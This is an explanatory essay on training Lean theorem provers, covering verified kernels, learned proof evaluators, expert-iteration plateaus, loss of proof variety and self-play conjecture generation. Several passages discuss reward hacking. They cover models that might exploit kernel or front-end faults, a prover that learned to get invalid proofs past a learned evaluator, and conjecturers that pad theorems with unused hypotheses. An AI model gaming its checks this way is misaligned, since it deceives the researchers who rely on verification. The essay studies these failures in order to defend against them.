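- It assumes that the set theory itself is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency.
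- The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a fault there could in principle have let a mistake through.
- The proof covers con-leche's code, but Lean's compiler and runtime turn that code into the program that actually runs, and these could have bugs.

To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner translated con-leche into Rust with AI and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. This second kernel, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to have the same bugs. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in an isolated environment. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption.

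The verified kernel, Con-leche, is also at least as fast as the official kernel. It executes about 31% fewer instructions and can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to very large projects, such as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has over 13 million lines, and another project with more than 50 million.

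### Has a training run exploited a kernel fault?

No published account describes a self-training run that exploited a fault in the kernel. The DeepSeek case involved the front end, Kumar presented the Collatz disproof himself, and OpenAI reported its findings to Lean's developers. Such a run may still have occurred without being announced. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says it's unclear whether OpenAI found all of its reported faults by deliberate search, or whether some first appeared when a model was trying to earn rewards.

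A training loop is less likely to find a kernel fault than something like `apply?`, because it can only reinforce behavior that the model produces at least once. `apply?` is a common command, whereas exploiting the kernel faults found with OpenAI's help in July required a metaprogram that sent an unusual definition to the kernel. A prover that fills in ordinary tactic proofs would rarely write such a program by accident, but a more capable model that understands Lean's code might do so on purpose.

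Developers could ban metaprogramming from the model's output, and some people proposed restricting it in Lean itself. De Moura rejects that proposal because an attacker could bypass the front end by writing compiled files or changing memory directly, so the kernel has to reject invalid proofs no matter how they reach it. His argument is convincing for Lean as a whole, but a training program can still refuse suspicious code as an easy extra precaution, since most provers don't need such code.

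Max and Thomas, who wrote the essay, disagree about how well people would spot a more sophisticated exploit. They bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish an incorrect AI-generated proof that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to recognize as wrong. A subtly wrong statement would also count. Max bets that it will happen, because training regularly produces models that cheat and companies are investing heavily in Lean as a source of rewards. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but he thinks the Lean community will catch them quickly.

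Thomas's main reason is that a proof has to pass through comparator as an exported file that can't run code, so experts can load it safely and examine it in many ways. For example, the invalid definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. He is more worried about a small exploit hidden in millions of lines, which a model can now produce easily.

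### The price of a safe check

Strict checking takes time, and a training run may need to check millions of proof attempts. AlphaProof searched with a modified, faster version of Lean, so only its finished proofs needed to be rechecked in ordinary Lean. If most attempts fail, these rechecks are a small part of the total work.

Rechecking in the kernel probably also takes much less time than running the tactics, since con-leche can check all of mathlib in under two minutes. Most of the time goes to running whatever the model wrote, which may include slow automation that eventually fails.

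In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) measured how long Lean took to check proofs while they trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with GRPO. Each training step produced 1,024 proofs, eight for each of 128 problems. Scoring them with 64 copies of Lean took about 420 of the step's 1,050 seconds. A few slow proofs held up the whole batch, so adding more copies of Lean barely helped.

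To speed this up, the researchers trained language models to predict Lean's verdict. They used 4.84 million programs that Lean had already labelled, and combined two models:

1. An 8-billion-parameter model reads the proof and outputs "true" or "false". If it gives "true" a probability below 50%, the evaluator rejects the proof.
2. A 4-billion-parameter model copies each remaining proof and inserts the goals and error messages that it expects from Lean. The evaluator accepts the proof if this copy reaches the end without an error.

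On 68,932 proofs by three public provers, the combined evaluator agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time, compared with 59.2% for rejecting every proof. Most of its mistakes were false acceptances. It accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs, and the overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 19% of the invalid ones. A kernel with that error rate would be useless for certifying a theorem, but a reward signal can be useful despite some noise.

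During training, Lean and the evaluator scored the same batch at the same time. When the evaluator finished, after about 90 seconds, the training program kept the verdicts that Lean had already returned, about 43% of the total, and used predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step from 1,050 to 720 seconds, or by about 31%. The researchers also tried giving Lean only 13 seconds per proof, which saved the same amount of time. These are the results on all 488 miniF2F problems, with Lean checking the final proofs in every case:

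| Source of rewards | pass@1 | pass@32 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 |
| Lean and the evaluator | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 |

The mixed rewards worked about as well as rewards based on Lean's results with the longer time limit, and a second run gave similar results. One reason may be that the time limit causes errors. When the researchers gave 870 timed-out proofs up to 600 seconds each, Lean finished checking 797, and 463 of those were valid. The ordinary training program gives every proof that times out a reward of zero, while the evaluator accepted about 80% of the valid ones.

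The evaluator became less reliable as the prover trained against it:

| Training step | Accuracy | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 87.9% | 17.8% |
| 125 | 81.9% | 25.7% |
| 250 | 81.7% | 28.9% |

The rise probably means that the prover was learning to write invalid proofs that the evaluator would accept. Weaker evaluators did much worse. By step 250, the 8-billion-parameter model on its own accepted 74.1% of invalid proofs, and a much smaller classifier accepted 99.6%. A learned evaluator therefore gives the prover a new way to get invalid proofs accepted, one that requires no knowledge of Lean's internals.

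The loss in accuracy had little effect on the final scores, perhaps because Lean still supplied 43% of the rewards and training made only one pass over the data. The share of invalid proofs accepted was still rising slowly at the end of training, so a longer run might give worse results. The time savings depend on the hardware. Kimina-Prover's developers used 640 processor cores for checking, and with that much capacity a learned evaluator would save less time.

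Expert iteration can use a learned evaluator to choose which proofs Lean checks first, without relying on it to decide which are valid. Milikic and colleagues tested this on ProofNet, where only 9% of the attempts were valid. Among groups of attempts that contained at least one valid proof, having Lean check one random attempt per group found a valid proof in 47.9% of the groups, and checking the one the evaluator ranked highest found one in 57.2%. With two checks per group, the figures were 63.2% and 72.3%. If the loop trains only on proofs that Lean has accepted, the evaluator's mistakes can waste time or cause a valid proof to be missed, but they can't put an invalid one into the training data.

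## Why does the loop stop improving?

Expert iteration usually brings smaller gains in later rounds, even with a reliable checker. The model learns only from statements it can already prove at least occasionally, and a fixed collection contains a limited number of these.

### The arithmetic of rare success

If a model proves a statement with probability p on each attempt, its chance of finding at least one proof in N independent attempts is

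$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With 64 attempts per statement, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one proof | Average number of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 58 |
| 2% | 73% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.006 |

One statement from the top row yields as many accepted proofs as 9,000 from the bottom row, so unless the loop removes repetitions, the model trains mostly on what it can already do.

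With sampling alone, a 73% chance of proving a statement in the bottom row takes about 13,000 attempts. Training can take much less compute if practice on other statements raises the success rate. If each round doubled the rate, it would rise from 0.01% to more than 2% after eight rounds. But if nothing in the solved statements resembles what is needed to prove the hard ones, the rate will stay the same.

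### More than 20,000 CPU-days on Lean-workbook

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this on a large scale in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*. They ran expert iteration on Lean-workbook-plus, a collection of about 82,000 machine-translated problems, and tried to prove or disprove each one. The first round allowed at most 10 search iterations and 50 seconds per problem, while later rounds allowed up to 2,000 iterations and an hour. They removed solved problems from the pool and retrained the model after each round.

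| Outcome | Statements | CPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Proved or disproved | 14,075 (17%) | 331 (1.5%) |
| Still open | 68,200 (83%) | 21,033 (98.5%) |

The solved problems took about 34 minutes of CPU time each on average, while the unsolved ones took 7.4 hours each and produced no proofs to train on.

Many of the solved problems needed almost no search. Between about 3 and 8 hours of CPU time per proof, the number of problems solved in each additional hour fell by a roughly constant factor, which Wu and colleagues call a log-linear trend. If that trend continues, each extra hour of search per problem will solve fewer problems than the hour before.

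The researchers also trained a critic, a model that scores how close a proof state is to being finished, on pairs of states. In some pairs, both states came from the same successful proof, and the critic was trained to score the later one higher. In others, it was trained to score a state on the successful path above an alternative that had led nowhere.

In the later stages, the critic scored all the open statements, and the prover worked only on the half rated most solvable. This probably saved much wasted search, but Wu and colleagues report no comparison with a random half. The critic had learned from problems the prover could solve, so it may have scored similar problems higher.

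The 83% was not a fixed limit. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) mentions that the first Goedel-Prover had solved a larger and harder set of problems from Lean-workbook.

### False statements and gaps in difficulty

Wu and colleagues suggest that the open problems need longer proofs and more search, which is probably true of some, but others are false statements. The prover disproved 3,195 statements, or 23% of those it settled, and any false statement it can't disprove stays in the pool.

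A very large share of unsolved problems can be badly stated. Lin, Tang and colleagues had people check a sample of unsolved problems from Goedel-Pset-v1, an earlier Lean collection, and more than 80% were mistranslated. A mistranslated statement isn't always false, and this was a different collection from Lean-workbook-plus, but the result suggests that a loop can appear to have reached the limit of its ability when most of the remaining problems are faulty.

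The prover may fail to prove a true statement because the collection has no easier statements that lead up to it. OpenAI's 2022 set of inequalities, graded by difficulty, was one attempt to fill such a gap. Neither a false statement nor a true one that is far too hard ever produces an accepted proof, so the loop's results don't distinguish between them. Developers should remove or correct false statements, but add easier statements that lead up to the hard ones.

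### Easy proofs and short proofs

A loop can also accumulate proofs that the model learns very little from. Liang, Song and colleagues (*MPS-Prover*, 2025) collected proofs of over 30,000 theorems in 26 rounds of expert iteration. They then dropped every theorem with a proof of three steps or fewer, about 40% of the training data, and report that performance didn't suffer. Most of the dropped proofs used a few stock tactics such as `simp_all` and `nlinarith`. The model still got practice with easy goals, because the last few steps of a long proof often look like an easy problem. The researchers also removed steps that left the goal unchanged, about 5% of the data.

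*BFS-Prover* (2025) describes another filter. Each round starts with a deterministic search that always follows the model's most confident tactics. Any statement this search can prove counts as too easy, and the random search that collects training data concentrates on the rest.

Long proofs are rare in the training data because every tactic in a proof has to work. If a model picks a workable tactic half the time, it completes a three-tactic proof in 12.5% of its attempts and a ten-tactic proof in 0.1%. Most of the successful proofs are therefore short, and training on them gives the model little practice with long arguments.

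The search method can make this worse. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, best-first search guided only by tactic probabilities found proofs with an average length of 1.66. When the critic chose the states instead, the average was 4.44. The critic also improved the results on miniF2F-test:

| Searches per problem | Best-first only | Half best-first, half critic-guided |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
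| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

Both columns use the same number of tactic samples, though the second also uses compute to run the critic. Quadrupling the number of best-first searches added only 0.2 points, so this method had nearly stopped finding new proofs.

Short proofs can be useful for training. Lample and colleagues got much better results in their Equations environment by learning only from the shortest proof of each goal. Choosing the shortest proof of a hard theorem removes useless steps, which is different from training mostly on theorems that only need short proofs.

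The number of tactics is also a poor measure of difficulty. One problem from the 1984 AIME is to find f(84), where f(n) is n − 3 for n ≥ 1,000 and f(f(n + 5)) for smaller n. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote a proof of about 2,000 lines. BFS-Prover-V2, the successor to *BFS-Prover*, proved it with the single tactic `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which leaves the whole calculation to Lean's simplifier.

### Loss of variety

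The loop gets new training data from statements that the model rarely proves, so it depends on how well the model does over many attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. He et al. used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from existing proofs. The trained model solved more problems than the original with up to 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with hundreds of attempts.

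Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the experiment with the same starting model and added other training methods. Each method got 200 training steps with 512 proof attempts per step. These are some of the results on 200 held-out problems:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
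| GRPO with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Matching the filtered distribution, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |

With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the starting model, and its proofs were less varied. The average entropy of the starting model's tactic choices was equivalent to choosing evenly among about 17 tactics, and GRPO reduced this to about 5. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

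The last row of the table uses a different training goal. Take the starting model's probabilities π₀, remove every failed proof, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

This filtered distribution contains only correct proofs and keeps their original proportions, so an approach that made up 95% of the successes before filtering still does afterward. The parameter α controls how the new model approximates this distribution. When α is near 0, training heavily penalizes the model for giving low probability to any correct proof. When α is near 1, training mainly penalizes it for writing incorrect proofs, and the method behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning.

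Kruszewski and colleagues show that training once on the starting model's accepted proofs, as a round of expert iteration does, corresponds to α = 0. In theory, expert iteration should therefore preserve variety better than GRPO, but each round has only a limited number of samples. If the loop collects ten successful proofs of the statement above, there is about a 60% chance that all ten use the common approach (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). When that happens, the model trains only on that approach and becomes less likely to write the other one in the next round. Keeping a single proof per statement removes repetition, but it can discard the less common approach.

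The numbers in the table are noisy because each problem counts for half a percentage point. For example, pass@256 was 84.5%, 86.0% and 81.5% with α at 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. GRPO's 5.5-point drop is clearer than the 2-point gain from α = 0.25.

In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) sampled up to 64 proofs for each of the 244 miniF2F test problems from a reinforcement-trained version of the same model. On 120 problems, all the sampled proofs began with the same tactic. The model solved 42 problems with 32 attempts at each, and 64 attempts solved no more. Burton then forced it to vary its openings, mostly by supplying a different first tactic for each attempt. With 16 attempts, this raised the number of problems solved by about 12 on average over three runs, while rewording the instructions made no difference.

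Forcing variety helped the model solve more problems, but most were ones that other provers solved easily, and none were among the 117 that the other models in the study couldn't solve by ordinary sampling.

Burton blames reinforcement learning for the lack of variety, partly because the model's earliest version proved nothing. But this comparison leaves out the supervised training between the earliest version and the reinforcement-trained one. He and colleagues started from a model that had already had supervised training, and it solved 47.1% of miniF2F-test with 32 attempts. Burton's scores are also strangely low. Burton got 17.2% with the reinforcement-trained model, which Wu and colleagues list at 50.0% with 32 attempts, so something in Burton's setup may have limited the model.

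### Rewarding unlikely proofs

He and colleagues traced the problem in their own experiment to which proofs gained probability. GRPO usually made a correct proof more likely if the model already favored it, and almost never did so for the rarest correct proofs. This matters because raising a success rate by a fifth has very different effects at different levels:

- From 50% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 10 points, but pass@512 was already almost 100%.
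- From 1 in 512 to 1.2 in 512, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

Their remedy is the unlikeliness reward. For each statement, it ranks the G sampled proofs from most to least probable under the current model, and gives proof yᵢ the reward

$$r_i=R(x,y_i)\left(1-\beta\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right)$$

R is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. β was 0.25, so the most probable correct proof gets a reward of about 0.75 and the least probable correct proof gets about 1. Failed proofs still get 0.

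Researchers have also tried updating the model two or three times on each batch. Proofs the model was already likely to generate reach GRPO's clipping limit first, so later updates concentrate on the rare ones.

Each version trained for a single pass over 9,600 statements, with 32 attempts at each statement. The researchers counted how many statements each version solved during that pass. A model that never trained solved 7,707 with the same number of attempts, but it used less compute, because each training update added about 70 seconds to the roughly 120 seconds needed to generate and check a batch. The last column below is a rough estimate of what the untrained model would have gained by spending that extra time on more attempts. It assumes a gain of 2.4 points per doubling of attempts, the model's average rate of improvement between 32 and 128 attempts on held-out problems.

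| Training | Extra statements solved | Estimated gain from more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Default GRPO | 153 | 150 |
| Two updates per batch | 301 | 260 |
| Three updates per batch | 299 | 340 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one update | 316 | 150 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates | 358 | 260 |

By this estimate, default GRPO did no better than extra sampling during the run, while the unlikeliness reward did clearly better. The estimate understates the value of training because a trained model keeps its improvement after the run. Every version except the default also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. He and colleagues tested this penalty separately and found that it prevented the decline in performance at many attempts but brought little improvement by itself.

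In a larger run, the full recipe raised pass@128 on the held-out problems from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F-test the gain was smaller, from 49.2% to 50.6%. Kruszewski and colleagues found that the unlikeliness reward kept pass@256 near its original level without improving it. However, they used a much weaker penalty (0.001 instead of 0.10), so they didn't test the same recipe.

These experiments also left out nearly all false and hopelessly hard statements, two of the loop's main difficulties, because He and colleagues chose most of their statements from those an earlier prover had already solved.

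### Filtering and starting over

In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to keep expert iteration going for dozens of rounds. Their prover, BFS-Prover-V2, worked on about 3 million statements and ran about 10 million tree searches per round.

After each round, the researchers checked how much probability the model had assigned to each tactic in its successful proofs, removed the most and least probable tactics, and trained the model on the rest. The most probable tactics were obvious steps that the model could already produce. The least probable were often needlessly complicated, such as a powerful automated tactic with a long list of unnecessary arguments on a simple goal.

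When progress stalled anyway, they reset the loop:

1. The current prover solved all the earlier problems again, often with shorter and more direct proofs.
2. A stricter version of the filter discarded most of the steps in these proofs.
3. A fresh copy of a general pretrained model trained on the remaining steps, which replaced all the old training data.
4. Normal rounds continued with this model.

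The new model scored lower on miniF2F at first, then passed the old peak. Xin and colleagues think the old model had settled into a particular style of proof and that starting over let training explore other styles again. The final 7-billion-parameter prover reached 82.4% on miniF2F-test, compared with 73.0% for its predecessor, and a 32-billion-parameter version reached 86.1%.

The recovery after each reset is encouraging, but the chart follows only one sequence of models. The researchers don't show a second copy that used the same compute for more ordinary rounds without a reset, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the fresh start, the cleaner proofs or more searching. Polu et al. and Singh et al. had also restarted from a base model, but they did so in every round, not only at a plateau.

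The filter also conflicts with the unlikeliness reward. Xin and colleagues remove the most surprising steps from successful proofs, while He and colleagues give extra reward to the least probable successful proofs. Both could be right, since a surprising step may be either clutter or the key idea, and its probability isn't enough to determine which. Researchers could test this by deleting the step and checking whether Lean still accepts the proof.

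Adding proofs from outside doesn't always end a plateau either. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller BFS-Prover-V2 on about 40,000 steps from machine-formalized textbooks, and the model's scores on optimization problems fell. It learned to write valid tactics in the textbooks' style, but these often didn't advance the proof. They then had the model search for its own proofs of library theorems, which gave it new mathematics in a style it could already use.

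### Learning from failures

A failed search on a hard statement can still contain useful information. *OptProver* sorts the tactics in each search into three groups: those on a path to a complete proof, those that caused an error, and valid ones on branches the search never finished. Training then makes the successful tactic more likely relative to the alternatives at the same point.

The paper's example is the inequality Σ(uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0 for positive numbers. A tempting first step is to split off Σvᵢ, which is positive. Lean accepts this step because it is valid, but the remaining part can be negative. For example, it is −1 when there is a single term and u = v = 1. Any plan to prove both parts non-negative will therefore fail. A label that marks a step as a dead end can be wrong, because a search with a larger budget might have found a proof on an unfinished branch.

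Expert iteration can't learn from a statement until the model has proved it at least once. Kim and Yun's tactic rewards let the model learn from statements it never proves, but their benefit was small, and making the penalty for faulty tactics five times as large did not change the miniF2F result at 64 attempts.

Li, Tian and Wang found that training on repairs helped much more on PutnamBench than training on extra first-try proofs. A model that repairs its own proofs also makes new kinds of mistakes, and expert iteration updated the training data to cover them. During reinforcement learning, Lin, Tang and colleagues found that pass@32 levelled off for proofs written from scratch but kept rising when the model could correct its mistakes. This is probably because the model had seen few good examples of correction before.

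### Which remedies had a fair comparison?

| Remedy | What the comparison kept equal |
|---|---|
| Spending effort on the most solvable statements (Wu and colleagues) | No comparison |
| Larger search budgets for hard statements (Wu and colleagues) | No comparison |
| Filtering tactics and restarting from a base model (Xin and colleagues) | No comparison |
| Rewarding unlikely proofs (He and colleagues) | Attempts per statement, but not training time |
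| Matching the filtered distribution (Kruszewski and colleagues) | Attempts and training steps |
| Rewards for single tactics (Kim and Yun) | Attempts per problem at test time |
| Training on repairs (Li, Tian and Wang) | Proofs per problem at test time |

The arithmetic alone gives reason to think that choosing problems by success rate helps, and AlphaProof's matchmaker and Goedel-Prover-V2 both did this. Removing duplicates has a similar justification, and Polu and colleagues found it important for stability. Neither argument is enough to estimate how much compute these methods save.

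The better-controlled experiments mostly tested short training runs, often a single pass over the data. They show that some methods get more out of the same number of attempts. But a plateau appears only after many rounds, and the researchers who ran that many changed several things at once. A convincing test would be to copy a stalled loop and give each copy the same compute but a different remedy.

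Every remedy here also uses the same set of statements, so at best the prover learns all it can from that set. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a project that responded to the plateau by having a model write new statements that the prover could barely prove.

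## Can a prover write its own problems?

When a prover stops finding new proofs in a fixed set of statements, researchers can train a model to write more statements. In this setup, called self-play, a conjecturer writes statements, a prover tries to prove them, and both learn from the results. Lean can check the proofs, but not whether a statement was worth practising on.

### Why "provable" is not enough

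Lean accepts both of these theorems:

```lean
theorem comm_old (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
theorem comm_new (a b : ℕ) (h : a < 7) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The top line is the theorem that the order of addition doesn't matter. The bottom line adds the hypothesis that a is less than 7, which the proof never uses. Replacing 7 with 8, 9 and so on produces endless variants of the same theorem. If the conjecturer were rewarded for every provable statement, it could earn the full reward with these variants while the prover learned almost nothing.

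A simple defence is to discard anything that existing automation can prove. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 mathlib files. Only 3,776 (31%) were both well formed and too hard for `aesop`, a general-purpose Lean tactic. But adding an unused hypothesis to a theorem that is too hard for `aesop` usually leaves it too hard, so this filter doesn't stop the conjecturer from padding difficult theorems.

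### How STP chooses its conjectures

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained one language model to act as both conjecturer and prover. To teach it to write conjectures, they looked for pairs of theorems in the same mathlib file whose proofs use the same lemma. The model read the lemma and the earlier theorem with its proof, and learned to write the later theorem. Each round of self-play then works like this:

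1. The model reads a statement it has already proved, the proof, and usually a lemma from that proof. It writes a related conjecture.
2. It makes 32 attempts to prove each conjecture and each statement in the original collection that is still unproved. At most half of the attempts go to conjectures.
3. Lean checks the attempts.
4. The model trains on accepted proofs from the last three rounds, leaving out statements that it proves at least half the time.
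5. It also trains on a selection of its own conjectures, so that it writes more like them.

The selection in step 5 determines what kind of conjecture the model learns to write. Dong and Ma used four rules:

| Aim | Rule |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Keep conjectures that the model proved in 1 to 8 of its 32 attempts |
| Relevance | Require the proof to use the lemma that the conjecturer was given |
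| Elegance | Drop the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement |
| Variety | Give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements |

The elegance rule is meant to penalize long statements with short proofs. A 50-character statement whose shortest proof has 100 characters scores 2, but if the conjecturer pads the statement to 400 characters, the score falls to 0.25. Adding one short unused hypothesis barely changes the score, so a hard theorem padded this way could still pass.

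Dong and Ma added the variety rule because their early conjectures were mostly algebraic manipulations, even when the original statement was about number theory. The rule matches each unproved statement with the most similar conjecture, then weights each conjecture according to how many matches it gets, up to about three times the average. If 60% of the unproved statements are about number theory, number theory conjectures can get about 60% of the weight even if they are only 30% of all conjectures.

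To keep the model from forgetting earlier skills, Dong and Ma periodically retrained it from the base model on the proofs collected so far. They retrained it once more at the end, using only statements that the model had proved in at most a quarter of its attempts and at most 16 proofs per statement.

Some of the resulting conjectures are sensible exercises. Given the statement that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the model produced the generalization that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every n ≥ 1. Others are odd. Given that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, the model produced the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0.

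### Did STP's conjectures help?

STP ran for 48 rounds in Lean and generated 3.6 million conjectures, 241 million proofs and 51.3 billion tokens. By the end it had proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, from the 2024 run by Wu and colleagues. (Their total of 17% also counts disproofs.)

The increase from 13.2% to 28.5% doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures, because the two projects used different models, search methods and amounts of compute, and slightly different versions of the collection. STP also started from a DeepSeek prover that had already been trained with expert iteration on LeanWorkbook.

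Dong and Ma's baseline is a better comparison. It started from the same model as STP but used ordinary expert iteration, making 64 attempts at each statement, while STP made 32 at the statement and 32 at a conjecture. For the same number of generated proofs, STP proved more of LeanWorkbook. Writing the conjectures added little computation, since the model generated over 60 proofs for each one. The main chart shows the weaker of two versions of expert iteration, but the stronger version also did worse than STP.

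This comparison uses equal numbers of proof attempts, but not equal total compute. STP had more accepted proofs to train on, but training took less than a quarter of the TPU time in both methods, so the difference in compute was probably modest.

A separate run with Isabelle shows most clearly why STP has an advantage. At one point, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, which left expert iteration with almost no new proofs to learn from. By contrast, the model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures.

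Dong and Ma also tested whether the conjectures were useful beyond LeanWorkbook. They repeated the final retraining without the proofs of conjectures and compared the models at 128 attempts per problem:

| Final training data | miniF2F-test | ProofNet-test |
|---|---|---|
| Without proofs of conjectures | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| With proofs of conjectures | 61.2% | 19.5% |

This comparison understates the conjectures' total effect if they also helped the model find the LeanWorkbook proofs that both versions trained on. It also doesn't show which of the four selection rules mattered.

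The 28.5% is also closer to the maximum than it looks. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the remaining statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, often because the original problem left out an assumption. From this small sample, they estimate that a perfect prover would reach between 38.7% and 68.5%.

### A teacher with rules written by experts

STP judges a conjecture mainly by the prover's success rate. Experts can instead specify what a good problem looks like. Laurent and Platzer (2022), in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, did this for loop invariants, which are facts that are true before a loop starts and remain true after every pass. People use them to prove that programs are correct.

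For example, suppose a program repeatedly replaces x with x + y and then adds 1 to y, while y is below 1000. The aim is to prove that x ≥ y at the end. That fact alone is not an invariant, because x = 0 and y = 0 become x = 0 and y = 1. But if x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0 are also true at the start, all three facts remain true.

Generating such problems at random and keeping the valid ones gives mostly trivial examples. For instance, a program easily passes this filter if its final claim only restates that the loop has ended, such as "y is at least 1000", which makes the invariant irrelevant.

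Laurent and Platzer trained a teacher agent to generate better problems in three steps. First, a program picks requirements at random, for example that the loop must contain an "if" statement. The teacher then builds a problem and loses reward for every requirement it misses and for useless parts, such as a piece of the invariant that the proof doesn't need. Finally, random changes that keep the problem valid add more variety. Because the requirements change each time, the teacher can't keep producing one easy type of problem.

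They trained the teacher first, then used 50,000 of its problems to train a solver. The test was Code2Inv, a set of 132 programs from outside the system. The solver had to choose every step without searching:

| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 18.4% |
| Trained on problems from an untrained teacher | 39.7% |
| Trained on problems from the trained teacher | 61.5% |

The teacher's training clearly improved the solver, but these problems weren't hard to solve by search. The researchers' hand-written strategy, combined with ordinary tree search, solved all 132 in seconds. The method also needs experts to write requirements for each new subject, and this teacher never adjusted its problems to the solver's progress.

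### Starting from the axioms

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) tried to do without any human examples. Their system, Minimo, starts with a randomly initialized language model and the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. As the model writes a conjecture, the software allows only symbols that can lead to a well-formed statement, so even an untrained model can write well-formed conjectures.

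Minimo measures a statement's difficulty by the probability the current model gives to the proof it found. It labels a statement hard if its proof is among the least likely 10% in the batch, and trivial if its proof is among the most likely 50%. The model learns to write statements of a requested difficulty, and Minimo requests hard ones in the next round.

At first, Minimo proves only 10–20% of its conjectures, but it also learns from failed searches. For instance, while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then trains on that derivation as a proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Without this technique, called hindsight relabeling, the provable conjectures became easy and remained so.

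After five rounds of 200 conjectures, the model had also improved at proving theorems written by people. The tests were 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, a popular introduction to Lean. Only the final version of the model proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, where n + 1 means the number after n. The proof uses induction and works only if the induction is on the right variable.

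Minimo mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, the statement with the longest proof in the last round was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. Multiplying by e changes nothing, so this only restates the hypothesis with extra symbols. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo can't save a theorem and use it as a lemma, so every proof has to start from the axioms, and the proofs of deeper results quickly become too long to find.

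In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) added a library of lemmas in propositional logic. Their system keeps general theorems that it has proved before but can't reliably prove again, since these save the most work as lemmas. It discards a theorem that can be obtained by substituting formulas for the variables in another. For example, it keeps A → A and discards (A → B) → (A → B).

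The system found tens of thousands of theorems and proved some human-written problems. Language models also did better when given its theorems as lemmas. However, its test for generality doesn't remove theorems with unused hypotheses. For example, B → (A → A) adds the unnecessary assumption B to A → A, but it passes the test because no substitution turns A → A into it. Only the system's preference for theorems that are hard to prove again would keep B → (A → A) out of the library.

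### Self-play in 2026

Probably the strongest self-play prover of 2026 is SGS, which Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, introduced. Three copies of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 serve as prover, conjecturer and guide. STP's conjecturer starts from a solved statement, whereas this one reads an unsolved problem and writes a simpler one that might help with it. The guide then scores the new problem. The conjecturer's reward, before rescaling within each batch, is

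$$R=(1-s)\times\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

Here s is the share of the prover's eight attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if none succeed or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the statement has an unnecessary hypothesis. The reward is also zero if complexity is 3 or 4.

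Suppose the prover solves a problem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives the problem 4 for relevance and 0 for complexity. An unused hypothesis would lower the reward from 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 to 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The guide discourages such padding, but a padded problem can still earn most of the reward.

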